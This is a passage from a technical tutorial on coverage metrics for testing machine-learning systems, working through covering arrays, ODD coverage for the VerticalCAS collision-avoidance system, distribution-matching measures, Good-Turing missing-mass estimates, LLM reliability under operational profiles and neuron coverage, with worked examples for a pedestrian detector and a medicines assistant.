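Testers call such a list a *covering array*. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several programs that generate them, including ACTS and PICT.

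Nine pictures cannot cover every allowed pair of conditions. Light and distance form nine pairs, and so do rain and distance, so in a set of nine each light level and each rain level would appear exactly three times. Six pictures would then have no rain or light rain, and these would include all three night pictures, because the domain excludes heavy rain at night. The other three would have to cover four pairs, since day and dusk must each appear with no rain and with light rain. If the domain allowed heavy rain at night, nine pictures would be enough, even though there would be one more pair to cover.

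The same ten pictures look much worse at higher values of t:

| t | Allowed combinations | Covered by the ten pictures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| 2 | 66 | 66 | 100% |
| 3 | 164 | 95 | 58% |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 5 | 96 | 10 | 10% |

One of the missing triples is a near pedestrian in low-contrast clothing at night. Picture 8 shows a near pedestrian at night, pictures 9 and 10 show low-contrast clothing at night, and pictures 1 and 6 show a near pedestrian in low-contrast clothing, but no picture has all three conditions. If the detector fails only on that combination, the set covers 100% of pairs and still misses the fault. Covering all 164 triples takes at least 24 pictures, because light, rain and distance alone form 24 allowed triples.

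### A collision-avoidance system with 55 million states

Full-combination coverage is the strictest of these measures. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to make it practical for aviation, where the European regulator asks for evidence of completeness. Their case is VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft by climbing or descending. Five variables define its domain:

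| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | ±1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time until the closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 kinds | 9 | 1 |

Multiplying the third column gives 55,296,000 combinations. Reducing two variables to one bin each leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000.

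The next reduction comes from physics. Stefani and colleagues count a near collision when the vertical gap at the closest approach is below 100 feet. In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level, so only one's own aircraft can close the gap, at no more than 3,200 ft/min or 53.3 feet per second. In τ seconds it can close at most 53.3 × τ feet. The largest gap that could still end in a near collision is therefore

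h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × τ).

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet, and the count excludes anything further apart. At about 26 seconds or more, the limit is 1,500 feet and excludes nothing.

A second constraint removes every state in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. Applying the altitude limit to the centre of each bin leaves 152,832 combinations. The aircraft are moving apart vertically in half of these, and removing that half gives the published total of 76,416.

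Stefani and colleagues then checked 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier work. These rows cover 6,455 of the original 192,000 combinations (3.36%) but only 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 (2.62%), so more than two thirds of the covered combinations were among those they had removed. The number of rows is a poor measure of completeness here, because there are about 300 rows for every covered combination. Spread evenly, the rows could have covered each remaining combination 25 times. The earlier scenarios weren't designed for coverage, and the useful result of the check is a list of the 74,415 missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

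Stefani and colleagues write that their constraints discard no safety-relevant combination. That is doubtful, and the reductions before the constraints need a defence too.

Putting all values of the previous advisory in one bin ignores their effect on the output. The system uses the previous advisory to keep its advice consistent from one moment to the next, so the same positions and speeds can lead to different advice depending on the previous advisory. Stefani and colleagues reply that they are testing whether the advice suits the geometry of the encounter. That narrows the claim, since a test set with 100% coverage could still miss a fault that appears only after a particular earlier advisory.

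Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed also narrows the claim to encounters with an aircraft in level flight, and it lowers the altitude limit. If both aircraft can climb or descend at 3,200 ft/min, the limit at 10 seconds rises from 633 to 1,167 feet, so a gap of 900 feet becomes dangerous again. Stefani and colleagues give this correction for cases where both aircraft manoeuvre.

The altitude limit is sound for level encounters, except at its edges. The bin from 120 to 150 feet and 0 to 1 second is excluded because its centre fails the test, but it contains reachable points, such as 130 feet with 0.9 seconds left, where the limit is 148 feet. Keeping every bin that contains any reachable point would fix this with little extra work.

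Removing diverging aircraft is the hardest step to justify. Suppose one aircraft is 15 feet below the other and descending at 100 ft/min, five seconds before they pass. They are moving apart vertically but will pass only 23 feet from each other. The constraint also assumes that the pilot keeps descending, whereas the altitude limit allows for any change of speed. A faulty system might tell that pilot to climb, and a test set without diverging aircraft would never reveal the fault.

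### Wider bins

Every count so far depends on where somebody drew the lines between bins. Take ten pictures of pedestrians at 4, 7, 9, 12, 14, 18, 22, 26, 33 and 48 metres, and a domain that runs from 0 to 60 metres:

| Width of each bin | Bins | Bins with a picture | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| 10 m | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 20 m | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The score rises from 67% to 100% without a single new picture, and there is still nobody between 33 and 48 metres.

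The effect multiplies when there are several attributes. If Stefani and colleagues doubled the width of all their bins, the 192,000 combinations would become 24,000. The same rows would cover at least 3.4% of these, since merging bins in equal groups never lowers the score, and might cover as much as 27%. A single row would give complete coverage if each variable had only one bin.

Stefani and colleagues warn that large bins can hide safety-critical gaps and that small ones make the count unmanageable. They propose narrower bins where a variable matters more for safety, but their case study uses a constant width for each variable. Their height bins are 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, which at least ties the width to something physical. For the shuttle, an engineer could choose distance bins narrow enough that a pedestrian's height in pixels changes by no more than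 a fifth within each bin. However they choose the widths, the engineers should fix them before looking at the data and report them next to the score.

### Projection coverage and datasets built from pairs

Cheng and colleagues applied this kind of counting to driving data in 2018. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, define *k-projection coverage*, which is t-way coverage with weights. Experts give each value a weight, and the usual version multiplies the weights in a combination to get the number of pictures it needs. Extra pictures beyond that number earn nothing:

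coverage = sum of min(pictures found, pictures needed) / sum of pictures needed.

If the shuttle's engineers give low contrast a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 1, each of the 11 pairs that include low contrast must appear in two pictures. The total needed rises from 66 to 66 + 11 = 77, of which the ten pictures supply 74, or 96%. Low contrast still needs to appear a second time with day, with heavy rain and with middle distance, and one new picture combining all four values would be enough.

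Small values of k keep the number of combinations manageable. Cheng and colleagues give the example of 20 attributes, and their figures fit three values for each. That gives about 3.5 billion full combinations, but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples (the paper prints 10,260, apparently a slip). Small values of k also make exclusions easier to handle. Counting all the allowed full combinations can be extremely hard when there are many rules, but a solver can check pairs one at a time to see whether any allowed combination contains them.

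In one driving example, covering every possible pair of six road and traffic conditions took six generated pictures in addition to the five existing ones. One pair was impossible, because a car can't be in the second lane of a one-lane road.

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues used pairwise testing to design datasets at Bosch. One scene, a child crossing the road in front of a car, has ten attributes whose values can be combined in 11,520 ways. Requiring wet or icy roads to have reflections reduces this to 9,216. The tool PICT covered all 321 pairs of attribute values with 21 tests and all triples with 73. The team's eight existing scenarios covered 175 of the pairs, and 15 additional scenarios covered the rest.

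They also drew tests at random to imitate untargeted data collection. Sets of 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs on average, and sets of 50 missed about three. Sets of 100 usually covered every pair. For this small model, a covering array needs roughly four fifths fewer tests than random selection.

With this approach, adding an attribute later requires few new tests. A road model with 15 attributes and 1.8 trillion combinations needed 420 tests. When Gladisch and colleagues added road friction, they needed only 63 more, even assuming that all the existing tests had normal friction.

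Gladisch and colleagues found gaps in Cityscapes, a public dataset of street pictures, by recording which of 34 kinds of object or region appear in each picture. The 2,307 training pictures covered 89.8% of the pairs, and the 464 validation pictures covered 82.9%. The test-generation tool PICT calculated that 13 well-chosen pictures could cover every pair, but it had no rules about which kinds can appear together. Some gaps came from the labels, such as the one for the camera's own vehicle, which had the same value in every training picture. A larger dataset of 10,557 pictures covered 96.4% of the pairs. The experiments didn't test whether a pairwise set exposes more of a detector's mistakes.

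*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes LV-CIT, a tool that covers combinations of labels for pictures showing several kinds of object.

### Comparing two datasets

A test set can cover every pair and still contain conditions the model never saw in training. *Set-difference coverage* measures this. For test data T and training data S, it is

(t-way combinations in T but not in S) / (t-way combinations in T).

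Despite the name, a low value is good, and 0 means that every combination in the test data also occurs in the training data. Suppose the shuttle's training pictures include every allowed pair except those with night. The ten test pictures contain nine pairs with night (two with rain, three with distance, two with occlusion and two with contrast), so the value is 9/66, or 14%. If the two data sets are swapped, the value is 0, because the test pictures include every pair in the training data.

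Cody and colleagues tried the measure on handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15° to 90°. Each image had four attributes: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark it is, and its region in a map of the images drawn by another neural network. They then split the rotated images by whether each contained a pair of values missing from the training data:

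| Rotation | Accuracy, all pairs seen in training | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

Images with new pairs are clearly harder to classify. But at a rotation of 60°, the classifier got more than two thirds of the images wrong even when it had seen all their pairs. Rotation, which wasn't on the list of attributes, caused these errors.

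Cody and colleagues present their results as a reply to critics who had found no link between coverage and errors on natural inputs, but the link they found is weaker than this suggests. The share of *training* pairs missing from the rotated images rose from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell. The share of test pairs missing from training, which one would expect to matter more, stayed between 5% and 10% with no clear trend. Without the map region, there was no correlation. The critics had also measured a different kind of coverage, that of a network's neurons, while Cody and colleagues measured coverage of the data.

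*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) continued the attempt to predict errors from coverage. Katragadda, Cody and colleagues used missing combinations of up to six values to decide which data people should label next in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023). On six public datasets, an established method that looks for disagreement between several models came first in seven trials, and the best coverage method came first in six.

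### Pairs in the medicines assistant

The assistant's attributes are mostly categories, so they need no bins. Here are five that a tester could count:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Task | dose, side effects, combining products |
| Language | English, Spanish, mixed |
| Medicines named in the message | none, one, several |
| User's role | patient, adult carer |
| Place in the conversation | opening message, follow-up |

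By coincidence this gives the same numbers as the shuttle, 108 combinations and 67 pairs, but the exclusions are different. If an opening message must name a medicine, 18 combinations and one pair drop out. If an opening question about combining products must name several, another 6 combinations drop out but no more pairs, because a user can still ask about combining products while naming one medicine in a follow-up such as "And with paracetamol?" That leaves 84 combinations and 66 pairs. Covering the pairs takes at least nine messages, since task and language alone form nine pairs.

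The question "¿Puedo tomar ibuprofeno con cetirizina?" covers ten of these pairs, including "combining products" with "several medicines". But this pair is far too coarse for safety, because a question about ibuprofen with aspirin, which raises the risk of bleeding, would count as the same pair. The tester should add attributes for the first and second medicine. If the approved list has 50 ingredients, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of different ingredients. That is a manageable number to test on a text system, and these pairs are much closer to the combinations that could hurt somebody.

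Tagging errors can distort this count, just as they distorted the count of hail pictures.

### How many conditions a fault needs

Testers use small values of t because they expect most faults to depend on only a few conditions at once. There is some evidence for this in ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which tests of 2-way to 4-way combinations could find more than 90% of software failures. That is plausible for hand-written programs, where a wrong branch often depends on two or three conditions in the code.

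The evidence is mixed even for ordinary software. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) used train control software into which researchers had inserted faults. Tests of all pairs found 52% of the faults on average, tests of all triples 57%, and tests of all 4-way combinations 60%. Inserted faults may differ from those programmers make, and the paper calls its results inconclusive. It suggests that tests that include timing and system state might do better.

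A more important difference is that one test of a combination reveals less about a learned model. When an ordinary program takes the attribute values themselves as input, one test often settles how it handles that combination. The shuttle's detector takes pictures, and millions of possible pictures fit "dusk, heavy rain, far, partial, low". The detector may get some right and others wrong. If it misses 10% of the pedestrians in such a combination, a test with one picture has a 90% chance of passing. The engineers need 29 independent pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Repeating the ten-picture design 29 times takes 290 pictures, which is still a small number.

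Some evidence also suggests that a detector's mistakes can depend on more than two conditions. In a simulator, Tuncali and colleagues varied the type of a car, its colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers. When the trousers were white, the detector missed one type of white car but found the pedestrian; with another type of white car, it found the car but missed the pedestrian. They concluded that errors arise from combinations of attributes and can't be summed up as, say, a failure on all white cars. They saw this as a reason to use covering arrays, although four example scenes can't show how many attributes a typical error depends on.

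*TestifAI* (2026) points out that earlier combinatorial methods for deep learning aim at diverse tests and don't model how interactions change a model's behaviour.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides a more direct test. It gave four vision-language models 1,500 questions about pictures. It changed each picture in five ways, such as blur, and each question in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. That makes 20 × 20 = 400 joint conditions per question, and it tested all of them.

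Each of the two Qwen models answered some questions correctly in the original version and under all 40 single changes. The models still got 29% and 26% of these questions wrong under at least one joint condition, even though only about 0.5% of the individual joint tests failed.

A pairwise covering array for this problem has four attributes (the kind and the strength of each change) and needs 25 tests. Since Wan and Wang knew all 400 results, they could calculate how many of the affected questions various sets of 25 tests would have found:

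| How the 25 tests are chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Where other models failed most | 80% | 80% |

Covering all pairs beat random choice but missed almost half of the affected questions. A simple rule that starts with the strongest changes did better than both, and better than the best of the 64 arrays that Wan and Wang tried. About 90% of the Qwen failures recurred when the researchers ran them again, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The percentages may not transfer to the shuttle, because the models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the failures involve altered inputs rather than weather or traffic.

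The evidence from ordinary software therefore doesn't show that a learned model tested with full pairwise coverage has few remaining faults. Pairwise counting is still an easy way to find pairs of conditions that a test set misses, and engineers can raise t where they suspect an interaction. For the shuttle, they might cover every triple of light, distance and contrast, which would include the nearby pedestrian in dark clothing at night. If they have results from an earlier detector, they can also start with the combinations in which it failed, as in the last row of the table, and use the covering array to look for failures that the earlier detector didn't have.

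## Whether test data match the conditions of use

Three of the ten pictures in the shuttle's covering array show heavy rain. That proportion is fine for finding missing pairs, but the shuttle won't operate in heavy rain 30% of the time. To estimate how many pedestrians the detector will miss in a year, the engineers also need test data in which each condition is as common as it will be in use.

Suppose the operator's records show how often the shuttle meets pedestrians in each kind of weather, and the engineers have two test sets of 1,000 pictures:

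| Rain | Actual use | Mixed set | Fair-weather set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 85% |
| Light | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Heavy | 5% | 30% | 0% |

The mixed set fills every bin, so it scores 100% for single values, but heavy rain is six times as common in it as in actual use. The fair-weather set is close to actual use, except that it has no heavy rain.

Two common measures of such a mismatch are Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and Cramér's V. Write p for a bin's share of actual use and q for its share of the test data. Then

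KL divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

V = √( Σ (q − p)² / p ).

Both are zero only when the proportions match exactly. For the mixed set, the divergence is 0.555 − 0.104 − 0.090 = 0.36, and V is √(0.2 + 0.15 + 1.25) = 1.26. For the fair-weather set, the divergence would be infinite, because the formula divides by a share of zero. A common remedy is to replace the zero with a tiny number. If that number is one in a million, the divergence is 0.49 and V is 0.23.

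The mixed set therefore matches use better by KL divergence but much worse by V. KL divergence mostly penalises conditions that are common in use and scarce in the data, while V is very sensitive to too many examples of a rare condition. Changing the tiny number from one in a million to one in a billion also raises the fair-weather set's divergence from 0.49 to 0.84.

### Altitude in a collision-avoidance system

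Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied both measures to simulated flights with VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart. They rated a divergence below 0.05 as "Excellent" and one of 0.5 or more as "Fail". For V, the corresponding limits were 0.1 and 0.4. These limits are the researchers' own guidance, not a regulator's. Some of the results, with 100 bins for each variable:

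| Variable | Target | Bins filled | KL divergence | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | Bell curve | 89.65% | 1.04 (Fail) | 0.17 (Good) |
| Own vertical speed | Bell curve | 64.35% | 1.55 (Fail) | 0.24 (Moderate) |
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | Even | 100% | 0.0002 (Excellent) | 0.001 (Excellent) |
| Distance to the other aircraft | Even | 100% | 0.024 (Excellent) | 0.021 (Excellent) |
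| Relative heading | Even | 95.29% | 1.16 (Fail) | 0.56 (Fail) |

The altitude data cover almost the whole range, but most examples lie within 500 feet of the other aircraft's height. The target distribution is broad and extends to 2,800 feet above and below. Most of the divergence comes from altitude differences of a few hundred to 2,000 feet, where the data contain far fewer examples than the target requires.

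KL divergence is very sensitive to empty bins, as it was for the fair-weather set, and Stefani and colleagues use this to explain why V came out as "Good". But empty bins can't account for a gap this large between the two measures. By the formula above, which they also print, if V is 0.17, only about 3% of the target can fall in empty bins, and that would add at most about 0.3 to the divergence.

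The disagreement more likely comes from how V was calculated. The paper's discussion describes a different calculation, which also divides by the degrees of freedom (the number of bins minus one, here 99) before taking the square root. This makes V about ten times smaller. Without that step, the altitude score would be 1.67, a clear "Fail", and the two measures would agree. The distance score supports this explanation. When two distributions nearly match, the divergence is about half of V squared, so a V of 0.021 should go with a divergence of about 0.0002, but the published divergence is roughly a hundred times that.

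The altitude data also fail a simpler check, because about a tenth of their bins are empty. Stefani and colleagues require at least one example in every bin for either measure to count.

They had meant to use the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data could have come from a given distribution. Its statistic is n × V², with V as defined above, so it grows with the number of examples n. Suppose a third test set for the shuttle has 803 dry pictures, 149 with light rain and 48 with heavy rain, an almost perfect match. The statistic is 0.1, far below the usual limit of 5.99 for three bins. If the set had the same proportions but 1.97 million examples, the size of their simulation data, the statistic would be 193 and the test would reject the data.

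This happened with the time to closest approach. Its distribution was almost exactly even, as intended, yet the test rejected it with every number of bins tried. A significance test checks whether chance could explain a difference, and with two million rows chance can explain only tiny differences. The test also assumes that examples are independent, but successive moments of one simulated flight are not.

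The targets are a larger source of uncertainty. Stefani and colleagues recommend taking them from real data if possible, and otherwise from reference simulations, physical reasoning or expert opinion, in that order. For the case study they relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions, such as a bell curve for vertical speed because aircraft mostly climb and descend at moderate rates. They acknowledge that the "Fail" for altitude partly reflects a target that is too broad, since real encounters cluster at small differences in height. The result shows that the simulations don't match the experts' curve, but it doesn't show whether they match real air traffic.

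### Recordings and the scenarios taken from them

Engineers can get better targets from recordings of real traffic, provided they extract everything that matters. If the shuttle records a child chasing a ball into the road, but the engineers' list of scenarios has no entry for this, the event will be missing from the test set.

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, treat this as a separate problem. Working at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, they ask whether the collected scenarios cover the ODD, and whether those scenarios capture what is in the driving data.

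To check coverage of the ODD, they sort scenarios into categories, such as "cut-in", and add tags, such as "truck". If N is the number of scenarios with a given category and tag, and n is the number required, then

tag coverage = average of min(n, N) / n over all pairs of a category and a tag.

They tried this on HighD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated almost 110,000 vehicles in turn as the vehicle under test and extracted over 200,000 scenarios. The 10 categories and 18 tags form 180 pairs. Every pair had at least ten scenarios, so tag coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, the coverage calculated from their counts is 96.6%. The rarest pair, with 12 scenarios, combines a lane change in front of another vehicle with a vehicle moving to the right.

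The other three metrics check what the scenarios capture from the recordings:

- *Time coverage* is the average of min(n, M) / n over all moments, where M is the number of scenarios under way at that moment.
- *Actor coverage* is the share of relevant road users who appear in at least one scenario. The engineers decide who is relevant, for instance everyone within 10 metres.
- *Actor-over-time coverage* is the share of the time a road user is relevant during which a scenario includes them, averaged over road users.

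About 75% of moments in HighD belonged to at least one scenario. Adding a single category, for driving with no vehicle ahead, would have raised this to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that a vague category such as "driving on motorway" would also give 100% but miss important details, and that falsely detected scenarios also inflate the percentage.

Actor coverage was complete for vehicles up to 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but not for those up to 15 metres ahead. In a traffic jam, the second vehicle ahead can be within 15 metres. None of the categories gave that vehicle a main role, although its sharp braking could affect the car behind.

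None of these metrics measures how well the test data represent the conditions of use. HighD contains 102,308 scenarios of following a steadily moving vehicle and 819 of merging into an occupied lane, but with n = 10, both count as fully covered. The tags describe only vehicles and their movements, so 100% coverage doesn't show whether the recordings include any rain. TNO leaves to future work a metric for how much of a vehicle's actual surroundings its ODD covers.

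### Questions nobody has asked yet

Even a perfectly sorted log may be missing conditions that will occur later. Suppose the owner of the medicines assistant sorts 2,000 logged questions into kinds, such as "dose of loratadine" or "ibuprofen with paracetamol", and 180 kinds appear exactly once. The *Good-Turing rule* estimates the probability that the next question will be of a new kind:

kinds seen once / number of observations = 180 / 2,000 = 9%.

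*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the rule to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The rule works because, when one question is removed from the log, its kind is missing from the other 1,999 only if it was the sole example, which is true of 180 of the 2,000 questions.

If a kind has probability p, the chance of missing it n times and then meeting it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The expected total probability of the unseen kinds is therefore Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ. The rule's expected estimate is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is higher by at most 1/n. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the expected squared error is at most about 0.618/n for any distribution. For 2,000 questions, the typical error is therefore no more than 1.8 percentage points.

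This accuracy depends on several assumptions:

- *The questions are independent.* If one user asks four follow-ups about the same pair of tablets, the log contains less information than 2,000 separate questions would.
- *Future questions come from the same distribution.* A log from January contains few questions about hay fever, and the rule can't foresee the spring.
- *The kinds make sense.* If every different wording is its own kind, almost all kinds appear once and the estimate approaches 100%. If the only kinds are "dose", "side effects" and "combining products", it is probably 0%.
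- *The recogniser sorts the questions correctly.* A misread product name can create a kind that appears once and doesn't exist.

The estimate also gives only the combined probability of the unseen kinds. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that most results in this field don't give the probability of each unseen kind. The 9% could consist of harmless questions about flavours or dangerous ones about overdoses.

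One example of a kind is rarely enough to test it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore propose measuring the total probability of all kinds with fewer than τ examples. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the share of observations whose kind appears at most τ times. If another 100 kinds appear twice in the assistant's log, then an estimated (180 + 2 × 100) / 2,000 = 19% of future questions will be of kinds with fewer than two examples in the log.

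The paper's main result is that kinds with fewer than five examples account for about 95% of the probability, both for movements recorded by a wristband and for hospital admissions. The paper emphasizes Good-Turing estimation, but these figures use each kind's share of the data as its probability, which gives unseen kinds a probability of zero. The hospital figure means that 95% of 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times.

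The agreement between the wristband and hospital figures is weak evidence of a general problem in machine learning, although Pal and colleagues take it as a sign of one. Defining finer kinds can raise such a figure. In a public dataset of movements, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement split the same recordings into 78 kinds instead of 14. The 95% for the wristband data comes from an especially fine division.

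Their way of splitting up accuracy is more useful. Suppose the assistant correctly answers 95% of questions of kinds that appear in the log. If 9% of future questions are of new kinds, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0.91 × 95% = 86%, if it gets all the new ones wrong, to 86% + 9% = 95%, if it gets them all right.

### Reliability depends on the mix of tasks

In software engineering, the probability distribution of inputs in actual use is called an *operational profile*. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, bring it into the testing of language models. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. Their method, HIP-LLM, works as follows:

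1. Divide the tasks into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python.
2. Test the model in each subdomain and estimate its success rate. Subdomains of the same domain share some information, so results from one help to estimate another that has few tests.
3. Take the average of the success rates, weighted by the operational profile.
4. Raise this average to the power k to get the probability of k successes in a row.
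5. Repeat the calculation with a range of prior beliefs about the model, and report the range of results.

The experiments used four public benchmarks, two for coding and two for reading comprehension. The researchers had no real operational profile, so they weighted each benchmark by its number of questions. Reading comprehension made up 85% of the assumed use because its benchmarks are larger. The researchers say this weighting is a stand-in for demonstration and isn't suitable for a real deployment.

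The weights can change the result a great deal. On the reading benchmarks, GPT-4o answered 91% of BoolQ's yes/no questions correctly but only 55% of the school exam questions in RACE-H. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 90% and 84%. These accuracies give the following results for two possible mixes:

| | 90% BoolQ, 10% RACE-H | 10% BoolQ, 90% RACE-H |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one task | 87% | 59% |
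| GPT-4o, ten in a row | 26% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one task | 89% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten in a row | 33% | 19% |

A buyer would hardly notice a difference between the two models on single tasks with the first mix, but the gap is 26 percentage points with the second. Although both models are old, any model with uneven abilities will show the same effect.

Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile. With the benchmark weights, its accuracy table gives GPT-4o about 68% for the next task, the lowest of the four models tested, but in the text, all four score between 80% and 87% and GPT-4o ranks second.

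The researchers also tested HIP-LLM on artificial data with a known reliability of 58.6%. With small samples, its middle estimates were off by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points when the weights came from the dataset sizes, and by 0.4 to 1.2 points when they came from the true profile. With large samples, two of its middle estimates lie outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible, so the large-sample results can't show how much the true profile helps.

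HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a new chat, with no memory of earlier ones. The assistant's follow-up question "Can I take two?" breaks this assumption, unless the owner counts a whole conversation as one task.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues expect profiles to improve as usage data become available, and mention OpenAI's 2025 report on how people use ChatGPT. General figures like these would not suit the medicines assistant, but its owner has a log of the questions users ask. The owner can sort the logged questions and the test questions into the same kinds, calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions, and see which kinds are underrepresented in the tests.

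### Common conditions and dangerous ones

Test data that match use contain few examples of rare conditions, including those in which a failure would do the most harm. Suppose one logged question in a thousand is about taking a painkiller with warfarin. A random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. The assistant could score 99% on such a sample and still give advice that causes a fatal bleed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues likewise write that a system can be reliable but unsafe.

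Stefani and colleagues want the same dataset to match the target distribution and then to contain every relevant combination of conditions. If the shuttle's rarest combination occurs once in a million encounters, a dataset with the right proportions needs about a million pictures to include it once. Adding rare cases to a smaller sample would give them too much weight.

Engineers can keep two test samples. They draw one at random from actual use to estimate how often the system fails overall. They fill the other with rare and severe conditions to find out how the system fails in them, so its proportions need not match those of actual use. Under this approach, the mixed set's V of 1.26 is not a defect if the engineers collected heavy rain on purpose.

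They can still estimate overall performance from such a sample if they know the true proportions. Suppose the detector finds 98% of pedestrians in dry weather, 95% in light rain and 70% in heavy rain. Its raw score on the mixed set is

0.40 × 98% + 0.30 × 95% + 0.30 × 70% = 88.7%.

Weighted by actual use, it is

0.80 × 98% + 0.15 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.2%.

The extra rain pictures also make the 70% estimate more precise, because a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 pictures of heavy rain. Heavy rain deserves this attention because it accounts for 5% of encounters but 39% of missed pedestrians. A miss in the rain may also be more dangerous, because the shuttle takes longer to stop.

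Weighting corrects only for attributes that somebody recorded. If the engineers took all their heavy-rain pictures at noon, the 70% may be much too high for heavy rain at dusk, and no weight for rain will fix that. The engineers also have to think of the severe conditions in advance, so they still need the random sample for the ones they miss.

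## Coverage of images and text without a table of conditions

If the shuttle's engineers receive 50,000 pictures from another town with no labels for conditions such as light or rain, they could pay people to label them, or run a recogniser and accept its errors. But labels cover only the conditions on somebody's list, so if smoke isn't on the list, the labels won't show that no picture contains it. The engineers could instead measure variety in the pictures themselves. Several methods do this, and they differ in what they count and in whether engineers can use the results to identify what is missing.

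### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the earliest of these measures, modelled on code coverage in ordinary software, which is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage is useless for a neural network, because almost any picture runs all the code. *DeepXplore* therefore counts neurons, the small units that each compute one number. A neuron is active if its output exceeds a threshold t, and

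neuron coverage = (neurons active for at least one test input) / (all neurons).

In an example network with four neurons and a threshold of 0.25, one picture produces the outputs 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.3, so it activates the first and last neurons. Another produces 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, so it activates the first two. Together the two pictures activate three of the four neurons, which is 75% coverage.

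The same 10,000 test pictures gave coverage scores of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks that read handwritten digits, so the score depends on the network as well as the data.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several later variants that divide each neuron's outputs more finely. One splits the range of a neuron's outputs on the training data into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside that range. If a neuron's output stayed between 0 and 2 in training, a picture that drives it to 2.7 raises this second score. A picture of meaningless static might do that just as well as a rare street scene. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) found that programs that generate tests to raise coverage produce many invalid inputs, unlike anything in the training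 distribution.

Neuron coverage can also rise just because the test set is larger, since each extra picture may activate one more neuron even if it shows nothing new. In experiments on image generators, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) found that most earlier criteria responded more to the number of inputs than to their diversity. It proposes measuring how neurons vary together, because trivial extra inputs hardly change those relations.

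*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, 2019) describes neuron coverage as a popular stand-in for how effective a test set is. The evidence suggests it is a poor one. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) cites three studies that found no significant correlation between neuron and layer coverage and the number of wrong predictions or faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached a similar conclusion about robustness.

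Even a perfect score would be hard to use. If neuron 4,017 has never been active, nobody knows what picture to take next.

*Surprise coverage* also uses the network's neuron outputs, but it gives each picture a single number for how far its outputs lie from those of the training pictures. It divides the range of these numbers into intervals and counts the intervals that contain a test picture. A gap might be "no picture with a surprise between 6 and 7", which is no more help in deciding what to photograph.

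### Combinations in a latent space

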